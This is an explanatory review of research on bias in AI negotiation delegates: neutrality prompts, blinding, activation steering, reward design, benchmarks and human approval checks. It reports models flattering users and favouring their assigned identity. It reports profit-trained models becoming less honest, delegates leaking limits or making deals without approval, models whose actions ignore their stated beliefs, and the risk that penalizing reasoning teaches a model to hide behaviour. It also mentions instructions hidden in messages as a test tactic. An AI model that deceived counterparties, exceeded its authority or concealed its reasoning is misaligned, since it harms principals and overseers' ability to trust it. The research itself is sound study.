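The evidence so far is discouraging for the idea that a language model, having no pride in its own objectivity, might follow an instruction to be neutral better than a person would. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used the system prompt to tell models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and then asked for their advice. In one test, the model rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave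 an average of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who had praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who had praised Gemini, by 5.12 to 5.05.

Across twelve versions of such tests, the ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Lehr and colleagues then repeated six versions with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The bias stayed the same in five and shrank slightly in the sixth, and the overall figure was 64.9%.

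The models in these tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, favored themselves, or whatever model they had just learned they were, rather than a principal. They are also old models. Still, the design resembles assigning a side, because one sentence in the system prompt reversed some of the judgments, while another asking for neutrality barely changed them. The neutrality instruction may have failed because it was so general. A model that doesn't recognize that a compliment to ChatGPT could bias it can't correct for that bias, even when told to be neutral.

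Giving a model the right answer works better at first, but the effect may not last. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that their chance of winning was 50%, the debaters started by betting 50% but grew more confident as they argued.

### Taking the other side's view

In one experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein review, participants wrote the most convincing essay they could for the opponent's side before they bargained. This did not make them significantly more likely to settle, and the gap between the two sides' predictions, if anything, grew. One possible reason is that people think of replies to an opposing argument as they write it out. Listing the weaknesses in their own case may give them less to reply to, because they start from what a judge might find wrong with it.

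Looking at a conflict from the other side can also change what people call fair without making them more generous. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied groups that had to share a limited resource. According to *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, half of the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take, while the others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. Compared with the first half, the second half said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but they then took more.

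*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* proposes that people who imagine what others are thinking, especially in a competition, expect them to be selfish and act selfishly in response. If the experimenters had recorded only the fairness judgments, they would have counted the exercise as a success. People testing AI delegates could make the same mistake if they measured only the delegates' private estimates.

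The effect of considering the other side also depends on what people see there. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argue that people who believe they have done more than their share of the work may feel more unfairly treated after considering what the others contributed. Similarly, an injured motorcyclist who considers the accident from the driver's point of view might conclude that the driver had even less excuse than she had thought.

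Yet across three studies, *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* found that perspective-taking helped negotiators discover hidden agreements and win more for themselves, while sympathy for the other side helped less and sometimes hurt. These results may differ from the earlier ones because the tasks were different. To find a hidden agreement, a negotiator has to work out what the other side values. For example, a bicycle seller who realizes that the buyer needs transport by Friday can offer to deliver it on Thursday for a higher price. When the only issue is how to divide a fixed amount, no such trade exists, and thinking about the other side may just lead a negotiator to expect greed.

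The nearest equivalent for language models is Ali's bargaining experiment. The proposer found far more deals that benefited everyone once it had a count of the groups that would gain from each plan. But software had worked out the other groups' positions for the model, and although this help improved its search for a plan, the experiment didn't test its judgment of fairness.

A smaller exercise may be more useful for a delegate that has only its principal's account. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, describes an experiment in which people read one side's arguments in a legal dispute and predicted how many jurors, who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both. They could see that half of the arguments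 were missing, but they didn't allow for it enough.

In a forecasting task with no bargaining, asking participants to evaluate the relative strength of the opponent's side greatly reduced the bias. The same question would be easy to add to an AI delegate's brief. Before estimating a price, a delegate selling a bicycle could consider how strong the buyer's case for a lower one might be, including any faults the seller hasn't mentioned. That might prompt it to ask the seller about the condition of the mudguard.

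### Hiding the side from the model

In the 1995 motorcycle experiment, pairs were more likely to settle if they learned their sides only after reading the case. Real litigants can't arrange that, but a developer can easily do it with a language model by showing the case file to a fresh copy that has no principal and asking it what a judge would award.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this approach with instructions to ignore the side. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 everyday disputes, over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or a roommate's dirty dishes. For each dispute, they set out the same facts in two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view. The model always received both paragraphs. Each dispute had four prompts, for a total of 240, and only the order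 of the paragraphs and the labels changed between them. Each party was "me" in two of the four prompts and "them" in the other two. This avoids the loss of details that Wang found in ELEPHANT's rewritten stories.

The model had to answer in one word which party it sided with. Christian and Mazor used log odds to measure how much the "me" label raised the model's support for a party. Each extra point on this scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Zero means the label made no difference, and a negative number means it made the model less likely to side with the user.

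| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 9.3 |
| Ignore which party is the user, or answer as if you didn't know | More than 11 | Between 2.5 and 6.6 |
| Do not be sycophantic or favour the user | More than 11 | −5.9 |

These numbers can exaggerate the practical effect, since a model that goes from 99% to 99.99% certain gains 4.6 points but gives the same answer. The pattern is still informative. The instructions did little for the small Qwen model, while with GPT-4.1, two of them reduced the bias and the third reversed it. A delegate that overcorrected like this would be no more accurate than a biased one and considerably less loyal, because it would undervalue its principal's case.

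Asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something may even move it further from a blind answer. In a related experiment, Christian and Mazor had the same models decide on loans, promotions and similar requests, with or without information about the person's race and gender. When they asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without that information, its answers differed from its truly blind answers by 9.24 points on average, compared with 3.85 when it received no special instruction. The difference was still 7.25 points when they gave it a version of the text without the race and gender, in the same conversation, and told it to consider only that version. The average bias for or against particular groups disappeared in that condition, so group averages alone would not have shown how much the individual decisions had changed.

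For the blind version of the disputes, Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of the model the same two paragraphs with random letters in place of "me" and "them". They then gave that copy's verdict to the copy whose prompt identified the user. Qwen followed the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. This reduced sycophancy much more than any of the instructions did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

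Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, which may be too strong. The copy that overruled the verdict could still see the labels, and it may have found its own slanted reading of the dispute more convincing than a one-word answer from elsewhere. The effect on the principal is the same either way, which is a reason not to give the delegate the final decision on the estimate.

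The models also rarely consulted a blind copy unprompted in these disputes, and when they did, they often sent it too little information. A developer would therefore do better to build this step into the software. Before the delegate starts work, the software could send the file to 20 fresh copies, with the parties labelled "D" and "Q", average their estimates of the award, and calculate the plaintiff's reservation point from that average. This would require some extra computing and cause a short delay.

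Blinding removes only the part of the bias that comes from knowing which side the AI represents. A file that consists of the plaintiff's own account will favour the plaintiff even if the parties are labelled only with letters. In the invented figures used earlier to separate the effects of the role and the brief, the one-sided briefs alone produced a gap of 14, and the role raised it to 16. Blinding would remove those 2 points and leave a gap of 14, which is still too large for a settlement when joint legal fees are 10.

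The blind copies therefore need the contracts, photographs and witness statements, not just the principal's description of them. They also need a neutrally worded account of relevant facts that only the principal knows, such as the bicycle's new wheels. Even then, a blind estimate can be wrong. If a model overrates plaintiffs in general, both sides' blind copies might answer 60 when the right figure is 50. The prediction gap would be zero, but the defendant would overpay. Christian and Mazor's disputes had no correct verdict, so their results can show that blinding makes a model consistent, but not that blinding makes it accurate.

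### Changing the model's internal activations

A developer who can run the model directly has another option, which is to alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. The usual method, known as activation steering, starts by recording these numbers when the model is about to agree with a user and when it is about to disagree. The developer then adds the difference as the model writes its answer:

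new activations = old activations + strength × (average when disagreeing − average when agreeing)

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, for sycophancy. On each of 25 topics, a user stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed, and a user stated the opposite opinion in a separate conversation. On seven topics the model agreed with almost everything, at an average rate of 93%. For example, it told cat lovers that cats are better than dogs and told dog lovers the opposite. Steering reduced that agreement by 89%.

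The model also became less willing to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Without this check, the method would have looked successful. Buchan reports reductions of 14% and 20% in different analyses. When the prompt no longer asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, steering cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, even at a lower strength. The method made the model more disagreeable in general, with the largest effect where it had the least basis for agreeing.

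The seller's delegate should raise its estimate when she shows it a receipt for new wheels, but not when she merely hopes for $240. Steering of this kind might make it respond less to both. It might also make a delegate slower to accept a good offer, since accepting is a form of agreement, although Buchan didn't test bargaining. More precise methods may do better, because the model's activations for flattery and for factual agreement were distinguishable, even though the steering acted on both. The results may also be specific to Llama, because the same technique only reduced sycophantic agreement from 96% to 85% on a Mistral model.

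Buchan's prompts produced a larger change than the steering did. Without any steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93% when the prompt cast the model as the user's friend, 5% when it gave the model no role, and 2% when it cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment. Removing the social cue from the text worked much better than GPT-4.1's attempts to ignore a cue that remained. If that holds for delegates, a developer should first check how the system prompt describes the relationship with the principal. A line such as "you are on her team and want her to win" may introduce bias that a later request for objectivity won't remove.

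### From better answers to better bargaining

Only two of these remedies have reduced impasses in the motorcycle case: listing weaknesses and learning one's side after reading. Warnings and essays failed there. Perspective-taking has helped people in negotiations with a hidden deal to find. By contrast, the experiments on models tested neutrality instructions, blinding and steering with single questions, which the model answered with a rating, a verdict or a yes or no. Blinding is the remedy most worth testing in bargaining, because experiments on both people and models support it, and a copy of the model that hasn't been told its side cannot favour it.

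The trial could use the 60 unpublished disputes proposed earlier, with two more versions. In one, each delegate would list the weaknesses in its case before estimating the award. In the other, each brief would include an estimate from copies of the model that were never told to represent a side. If this blind estimate closes the gap between the delegates' predictions but the number of impasses doesn't change, the delegates are either ignoring the estimate when they bargain or failing to settle for some other reason.

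A further version should give the remedy to one side only, because a company that deploys a delegate controls only its own. Babcock and colleagues had both members of a pair write a list, which a judge or mediator could require. In the lawsuit example, correcting only the plaintiff's delegate helps the plaintiff against a biased opponent but costs it money against a neutral one, so a principal who expects neutral opponents has a financial reason to leave the bias uncorrected.

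## Training a delegate to be loyal and accurate

The remedies so far change what a model reads or adjust its activations while it runs. A developer can also train the model itself, aiming for a delegate that pursues its principal's interests but makes the same private estimates whichever side it serves.

The two delegates' estimates have to match only when the delegates have the same information. If the seller tells her delegate about the new wheels, its estimate should equal what the buyer's delegate would give if it also knew about them. Their demands should still differ, so the seller's delegate can open at $260 and the buyer's at $180. The estimates must also follow the strength of the case, since a model could make them match by answering 50 in every lawsuit.

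### The stage at which models learn to agree

A common explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Each model started as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, then learned to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then went through preference training. After that, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while the final SmolLM3 is a blend of two earlier copies.

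One test used quarrels from the ELEPHANT benchmark, with each party giving their own account. The table shows the share of quarrels in which the model told both parties they were not at fault.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

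The base models' scores are weak evidence about their judgment, because each model gave almost the same one-word answer to every post. OLMo 3 nearly always cleared the writer, and SmolLM3 nearly always blamed the writer. The final Tülu 3 may also have simply learned to answer "not at fault", since it cleared 99.4% of the writers whom Reddit readers had condemned. The changes in SmolLM3's sycophancy score during later training are more informative. The score jumped when the model learned from example answers and fell during preference training, although part of the fall may come from answers with no clear verdict, which counted as not sycophantic.

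The other tests gave similar results. Across three models and three benchmarks, the fine-tuned copies already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained ones. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

That doesn't fully rule out the influence of human raters. Other models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training themselves, so the raters' tastes could have entered indirectly. The three models are also very small by current standards. Still, a developer who trains a delegate on example negotiations should check the examples before the reward. If they show delegates assuring clients that their case is strong, the model may imitate them. The developer could instead write each example twice, once for each side of the same file, with the same private estimate in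 both.

Rewarding correct answers may not remove a model's tendency to agree with its users. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage of training, when its developers rewarded it on tasks with checkable answers.

### Rewards for good deals

Rewarding a delegate for bargaining results can favour biased estimates. In the lawsuit example, a plaintiff's delegate that estimates the award at 50 settles with a neutral defendant at 50, while one that estimates it at 60 settles at 55. If a developer trains the delegate against that defendant and rewards it for higher settlements, the biased estimate earns more reward. The delegate could earn the same reward by keeping its estimate at 50 and refusing to settle below 55, but the reward does not favour that solution over the biased estimate.

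The reward also has to score refusals correctly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two Qwen3 models to buy and sell goods. The models first imitated negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 and then practised against GPT-4.1. The price-based part of the reward was the model's share of the available gain, or zero if the talks failed or the model accepted terms worse than its own limit.

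If the bicycle seller, whose limit is $200, receives a final offer of $190, her delegate scores zero under this reward whether it accepts or refuses, even though accepting loses her $10. A habit of accepting therefore never lowers the model's score and sometimes raises it.

The results fit that explanation. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but made deals less common, and reinforcement learning largely undid both changes. When no price could suit both sides, the smaller model sold below its limit in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Its rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5% against o3-mini, which was not used in its training. The larger model's rate never exceeded 0.25%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for such deals, so that accepting $190 in the bicycle sale would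 score −10.

Zero is also the wrong score for an impasse in a lawsuit, because the plaintiff in the running example nets 45 on average from a trial. A delegate that received zero for every failed negotiation would learn to accept an offer of 10 for the claim.

### Price alone, or price and failed deals

A reward for price alone has the opposite fault, because it ignores the deals that a stubborn buyer loses. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that show the difference. Three models bought single products from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller using an ordinary prompt, a fixed schedule that raised the offer steadily from half the budget to all of it, or a prompt containing the researchers' scoring formula, MERIT.

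| Buyer | Method | Talks ending in a deal | Average price paid | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompt | 99.6% | $278.6 | $22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 50.4% | $184.7 | $25.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT prompt | 99.1% | $270.1 | $30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ordinary prompt | 100% | $286.7 | $14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed schedule | 12.2% | $176.3 | $6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MERIT prompt | 99.8% | $276.9 | $24.1 |
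| Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 99.8% | $295.0 | $6.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 67.1% | $218.0 | $40.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT prompt | 99.8% | $281.5 | $19.6 |

Judged by price alone, the fixed schedule does best every time, though part of its lead may come from which products it managed to buy, since they ranged from cups to drones. When a failed negotiation counts as a gain of zero, as in the last column, the schedule comes last for DeepSeek but first for Sonnet 4.5, even though a third of Sonnet's negotiations failed. A developer should therefore score each failed deal by what the principal actually loses, which doesn't mean trying to close every deal.

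The MERIT score leans towards closing. For a single product, the formula is:

score = 1.0139 × (budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost) + 0.8812 × (asking price − price) ÷ (asking price − seller's cost) + 1.1049

The last term rewards getting the desired product, and a failed negotiation scores zero. For example, a buyer might have a $500 budget for a camera that is listed at $550 and cost the seller $400. Buying at $450 scores 2.20. Buying at $500 scores 1.40, even though the buyer gains no money. A buyer maximizing the score should therefore take $500 now unless holding out gives at least a 64% chance of getting $450, whereas a buyer who cared only about money would hold out for any chance of the lower price.

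People may well want the camera enough to justify some of that caution. But Oh and colleagues estimated the weights from people's choices between pairs of negotiations, many of them for different products, so the weights are an unreliable guide to how heavily to penalize a failed purchase.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of this work, only changed prompts, which raised the deal rates of three GPT models by 14 to 19 percentage points. The later version also fine-tuned a model on negotiations that people had preferred. Neither version tested whether the buyers' private estimates were accurate.

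The MERIT prompt instructs the buyer to slant its estimate of the seller's cost, putting it "as low as realistically possible". In an example from the 2025 version, a buyer assumes a cost of $300 and acknowledges that this is "probably a bit low, but helps me aim for a good deal". A model trained on thousands of such examples might stop distinguishing the slanted estimate from its best estimate, though nobody has tested this.

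### Profit and honesty to the other party

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for its own profit. Nothing in the reward encouraged deception, but on a scale from 0 to 4, the model's honesty towards the other side dropped by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. The trained buyer's advantage depended on its messages, and almost all of it disappeared when the researchers let the two sides exchange only offers.

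Such training conflicts with rules that developers publish for their own models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be considerate towards the other party in a negotiation and also to "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was looser about third parties. Its honesty rules mainly concerned the user, and it accepted that a model might tell a polite "white lie" when writing to someone else on the user's behalf. Inventing a rival bidder for a bicycle goes well beyond a polite excuse, but OpenAI's rule left more to the model's judgment than Anthropic's does.

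A developer who wants honest delegates therefore has to score honesty too. Suppose a lie about a rival bidder could gain the seller's delegate at most $30, the full contract zone, and transcript-review software catches half of such lies. The deduction for a detected lie must then exceed $60 to make lying unprofitable on average.

### A reward with two parts

None of these rewards gives the model a reason to keep its private estimate accurate. A second term could supply one:

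reward = principal's payoff − weight × (private estimate − award)²

The payoff includes what the principal would get from a trial if the talks fail. The squared term penalizes errors in the estimate. An estimate misses the award partly because it is off from the mean award and partly because the award itself varies around that mean. When those two parts are added and squared, the cross term averages to zero, because the award's deviations above and below the mean cancel out. That leaves:

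expected penalty = variance of the award + (private estimate − mean award)²

The model can't change the variance, so it minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the mean. If the mean is 50, reporting either 44 or 56 raises that error by 36. The best answer is therefore the same for both sides' delegates.

This is a proposal. No published trial seems to have trained a delegate with both parts, and there are at least two practical difficulties.

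One problem is that individual awards are noisy. If the award is equally likely to be 0 or 100, reporting 56 instead of 50 reduces the squared error by 564 when the plaintiff wins and increases it by 636 when the plaintiff loses. The average increase is 36, but a developer would need about 1,100 independent cases to distinguish it clearly from chance. Scoring the estimate against the average award of a panel of neutral judges would remove most of this noise. If that average typically fell within 5 of the true mean, reports of 50 and 56 would have average squared errors of about 25 and 61.

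The other difficulty is that the two parts of the reward can conflict. Suppose the plaintiff's delegate must use its reported estimate to set its reservation point, and it faces a neutral defendant. Each point of slant then raises the settlement by half a point. With a weight of 0.05 on accuracy, the reward is highest at a slant of 5, which gives an estimate of 55 and a settlement of 52.5. A weight of 1 cuts the best slant to 0.25, but no finite weight removes it. The conflict disappears if the delegate can report 50 and separately decide to hold out for more, because slanting the report then doesn't raise the settlement.

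### Reporting one number and acting on another

That freedom creates the proposal's main weakness. A delegate could learn to tell its principal, accurately, that the case is worth 50, yet bargain as if it were worth 56 and refuse any offer below 51. This would keep the penalty as low as possible, but the deals would still fail.

In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) trained a small model on a simple negotiation task in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each camper ranks the three privately, so there are six possible rankings. Before choosing its move, the model writes down a probability for each ranking the other camper might have. The model learned to do this by imitating another system and was not rewarded for its payoff. Its average squared error was 0.114, compared with 0.139 for treating all six rankings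 as equally likely.

The researchers then replaced the model's stated belief with complete certainty in the correct ranking, and its move changed on only 1.5% of turns. Replacing the belief with certainty in a wrong ranking changed the move on 1.8% of turns. The model had learned to write reasonable beliefs and make reasonable moves, but its moves depended little on the beliefs it wrote.

The model might have had some reason to ignore an inserted belief that clashed with the conversation. But even when nobody interfered, its moves often didn't match its own stated beliefs. It made the move that a simple planner would have derived from those beliefs on only 76 of the 181 turns that Cui and Lin could check.

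A developer could have software calculate the reservation point from the reported estimate, but then the estimate would affect the payoff again, and the delegate could gain by slanting it. Training two copies might avoid both problems. One would estimate the award and receive only the accuracy penalty. The other would bargain with that estimate in hand and be rewarded only for the principal's payoff. The bargaining copy could still ignore the estimate, but it would lose reward whenever doing so led it to turn down an offer that was better than a trial.

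Penalizing the delegate's written reasoning would be riskier, because a model can learn to stop writing about the penalized behaviour while continuing to do it. If a developer penalized partisan remarks in a delegate's notes, the notes would probably become neutral while the bargaining position stayed the same. Comparing a number with an award is safer, because the model can't improve its score by choosing milder words.

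### Whether the training would carry over

A developer would have to train the delegate mostly on invented disputes, since the average award is rarely known for real ones. The delegate would then have to handle real disputes over contracts, wages and neighbours' fences that it had not seen in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) offers some hope. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. By analogy, a delegate trained only on mock lawsuits might learn to be neutral only there. Adding examples in which it explains to clients why they need an unslanted estimate might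 work better.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment and Kutasov and colleagues' result is a measured success, so the two can both be true. But Lindsey's judgment is more recent and broader, so a company about to rely on a delegate should probably plan for the training not to carry over.

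In bargaining experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their models on cheap groceries and household goods, then tested them on goods in three higher price ranges. The shift in prices and the loss of honesty appeared in every range. This is a modest form of generalization because the rules of the game stayed the same, but the side effects of a profit reward may spread at least as easily as the benefits of an accuracy penalty.

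To test whether the training carries over to other kinds of negotiation, a developer could train on lawsuits and keep wage disputes and private sales only for testing. If the prediction gap closes in lawsuits but stays open in wage disputes, the training has not helped a union or employer that uses the delegate.

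## Supervising delegates and arranging the bargaining

Even a well-trained delegate may be biased in kinds of dispute that its developer never tested, so someone has to check its judgment while it works. Clients have a similar problem with their lawyers, and the legal profession deals with it by giving lawyers two duties. The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct are the basis for American states' own rules, expects a lawyer to assert the client's position zealously and seek a result that favours the client while dealing honestly with others. Rule 2.1, which appears in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 2.1 Adviser* (2006), also requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice".

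A lawyer can meet both duties because they apply in different conversations. The lawyer can demand 70 from the other side and tell the client that the case is worth 50. The official comment on the rule allows a lawyer to put bad news gently, as long as the advice stays honest. The client still makes the decision. According to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025), the lawyer may withdraw in the rare cases of "fundamental disagreement", sometimes only with the court's permission. A delegate could likewise tell its principal that a limit of 56 is a mistake, and then either keep to the limit or hand the negotiation back.

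Honesty alone doesn't remove bias. Spamann's law students had no reason to lie in an anonymous survey, but their predictions still favoured their own side. A lawyer who has come to believe that a case is worth 56 is being honest when they tell the client 56. The rule also requires independent judgment, but a client can't tell from the advice whether the lawyer's judgment is independent.

Suppose the defendant in the running example offers 48. In a candid report, the plaintiff's delegate would give its estimate of the award (50), how uncertain that estimate is, and what the plaintiff would keep after a trial (45). It would set out the defendant's best arguments, list the facts it has taken on the plaintiff's word, and make clear that its demand for 70 was a tactic. If the delegate recommends holding out for 52, it should say how likely that is to work. The plaintiff would gain 4 if the defendant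 agreed and lose 3 if the case went to trial, so holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 43%.

### Testing whether delegates do their duty

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, which tests delegates on the duties of agency law. It pairs each of 252 situations, such as a refund claim or a disputed hospital bill, with seven tactics used by the other side, making 1,764 scenarios. The tactics include very low offers, false deadlines and instructions to the delegate hidden in a message. Simple software plays both the principal and the other side, so every model faces the same opponent. If a delegate reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and doesn't move again.

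The main score, faithful success, requires a deal within the principal's limit if one is possible and no deal otherwise. The delegate must also be loyal, stay within its authority and keep the principal's secrets. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Delegate | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Accepted terms worse than the limit |
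|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program with fixed rules | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 78% | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 35% | 2% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% |

Across all 17 models, 48% of the deals involved at least one breach of duty, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a delegate is faithful. Most models were much better at staying within the limit than at keeping it secret. Liu ran the models with extended reasoning off or set low, and did not test the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

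Liu scored diligence and candour separately. On diligence, the models took the complaint to a higher level in 56% of cases where an institution refused to change its position. The candour score measures how often a delegate asked its principal to approve an amount the other side had not offered. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did this in 27% of scenarios, and the others did so in at most 7%.

None of these checks would identify a biased estimate that the delegate honestly holds. Suppose the bicycle seller's delegate thinks $240 is fair and refuses $225. It has revealed nothing, stayed above the seller's limit and reported every offer correctly. The test would count the lost sale as a failure, but could not distinguish it from one lost through clumsy tactics. If the buyer gave in and paid $240, the delegate would pass with a high score for price.

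The benchmark's software already calculates the best terms that a faithful delegate could obtain, so a researcher could ask each delegate to forecast those terms and then score the forecast. This would measure the delegate's optimism about what the other side will concede, but not its view of what is fair.

### Checking what a delegate refuses

Safeguards for delegates tend to focus on what the delegates accept. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a software guard that checked any step that would bind the principal, and the guard prevented nearly all unauthorized deals. But a delegate with a self-serving bias harms the principal by refusing good offers, and this kind of guard would let those refusals through because they don't bind anyone. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt made no significant difference to the model's faithful success.

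To check a delegate's refusals, a principal needs another estimate to compare with the delegate's. Before the talks, software could get one from a second model that isn't told which side the principal is on, as in Christian and Mazor's experiments. This takes a little computing, and if another company runs the second model, that company will see the principal's confidential papers.

The check fails if the second model reads the same one-sided brief. Its estimate may then almost match the delegate's, which may make the principal trust a wrong number more. The second model needs the principal's original documents and whatever the other side has sent. It could also list evidence it would expect in such a case but can't find. Software should choose what the second model reads, because the delegate's notes may be slanted. Even with the names removed, a phrase such as "our losses" would reveal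 which side the text came from.

The next step is to compare the estimates before the delegate refuses an offer. In this example, the plaintiff's delegate predicts an award of 56 and accepts no less than 51. But if the blind estimate of 50 is right, any offer above 45 is better than a trial.

| Defendant's offer | Delegate's choice | Choice based on the blind estimate | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
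| 44 | Refuse | Refuse | Lets the delegate refuse |
| 48 | Refuse | Accept | Holds the refusal and alerts the plaintiff |
| 52 | Accept | Accept | Lets the delegate accept |

The disagreement changes the decision only for offers between 45 and 51, so the plaintiff has to deal only with those. But random variation can also make two estimates differ. If single estimates vary with a standard deviation of 6, two unbiased ones will be more than 5 apart about 56% of the time. Averaging 20 estimates on each side reduces that chance to less than 1%.

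A bigger difficulty is that refusing 48 may be good bargaining if the defendant is likely to offer 50 next. The software should therefore step in only when a refusal would end the talks. That isn't always clear, because the other side can call any offer final, as some of Liu's simulated institutions did when better terms were available. The alert should tell the plaintiff that the offer is better than a trial, without advising them to take it.

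The plaintiff then decides whether to let the talks fail. Software has to enforce this step, because Liu's models made deals or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2–23% of scenarios. The software should also fill in the offer amount itself, given gpt-oss-20b's record.

Approving decisions takes the principal's time, and legal fees may grow while the delegate waits for an answer. More control may also lead to worse results. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they did better when a delegate bargained for them. A delegate that asked for approval only at an impasse could make every other decision itself.

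This step fails if the principal hears only the delegate's side. Cheng and colleagues found that people became more stubborn after talking to a model that agreed with them, so a plaintiff who has read the delegate's partisan reports for weeks will probably approve the refusal. The request should show both estimates, the offer and the defendant's best argument, in a standard form that the delegate doesn't write. The plaintiff may still refuse 48, perhaps because a public verdict matters more than the money, but will know how much refusing is likely to cost.

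### Models that work for both sides

A go-between can read both sides' documents, which a second model working for one principal usually can't. *LLM Information Fiduciaries* tested a go-between that owes duties to both parties and never bargains. In the experiment, 344 American adults negotiated in pairs over a teacher's sale of a web domain bought by mistake. In about half of the pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed a new one, which replaced the original only if both accepted. The other pairs kept their original deal.

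People have more reason to be open once the price is settled. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is undecided but can safely mention it afterwards. In 73 of 75 pairs, the go-between did not change the price and added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. People who had received a proposal were more satisfied with the final deal than the others (an average of 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90) and thought it was fairer (5.55 compared with 4.84).

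Older software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study, 163 pairs had deals that could have been better, and only 21 of those pairs improved them. The software required people to reopen the talks themselves and relied on preferences they had stated beforehand and couldn't revise.

The experiment used a single low-stakes scenario and measured satisfaction instead of actual gains. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the increase in satisfaction may come from the extra attention. More importantly, pairs who failed to agree never met the go-between, so the experiment didn't test whether it can prevent lost deals. Bringing the go-between in earlier would weaken the incentive to be open, because a party could hope to get a better price by misleading it.

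Some legal scholars doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while it also owes a duty to its shareholders. Others reply that the law already governs many people who serve several principals. In this experiment, the go-between's two duties rarely conflicted because it almost never changed the price. In a dispute over one sum of money, however, any change that helps the plaintiff hurts the defendant. A go-between could still give both sides the same neutral estimate of the award, based on both sets of papers, if the two sides trusted it enough to share them.

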